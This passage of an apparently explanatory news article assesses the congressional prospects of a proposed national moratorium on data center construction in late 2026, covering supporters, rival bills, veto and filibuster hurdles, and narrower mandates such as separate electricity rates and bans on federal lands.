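Congressional leaders showed little interest in a moratorium before the election. On July 1, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would soon vote on data center energy legislation but that a moratorium was "not on the table". *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) reported that even the much milder Ratepayer Protection Act failed in the Senate in September. Trump had said he would sign it.

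Supporters pushed harder after the election. On November 17, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol, where current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, said the president and the White House were "asleep at the switch" on AI. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who was not on the earlier list of cosponsors, said data centers were raising costs and straining the grid. Newly elected members Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan also called for a moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

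Josh Hawley, a prominent Republican senator from Missouri, also wants a moratorium. Newsweek reported that in mid-November he urged Senate Republicans to act on data centers and other issues before they lost their majority. But he and Sanders may not want the same kind of moratorium. Hawley's GRID Act concerns electricity costs, not AI products or lost jobs.

The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have to reintroduce it with a new number and a new list of cosponsors, and both chambers would send it to committee again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that a similar proposal is likely in the new Congress but that its prospects are unclear.

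The bill would have better-placed allies in a Democratic House. Frank Pallone would likely chair the Energy and Commerce Committee and could give it a hearing. In July he threatened a national moratorium if Democrats regained the House (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). But he also wants guardrails for the industry and could use the threat of a moratorium to get them. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for most House debates.

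Passing the bill would still be very difficult. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who supports rapid construction, will be president until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House if every member voted. Data Center Watch found only 57 winning House candidates who supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government.

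Narrower restrictions have a better chance. Tarnowski expects Democrats to push for more federal mandates because voluntary standards won't satisfy many of them. Lauren Bridges, a media studies professor at the University of Virginia, told Edwards that the mandates could include separate electricity rates for data centers, reporting on water and emissions, and an end to nondisclosure agreements.

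A dozen Democrats in Congress have also called for limiting or banning data centers on public lands. According to Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026), they did so after ProPublica reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's AI push, had tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. A ban would matter most in the Mountain West, where the federal government owns much of the land. It wouldn't affect projects on private farmland, such as Meta's in Mason County.
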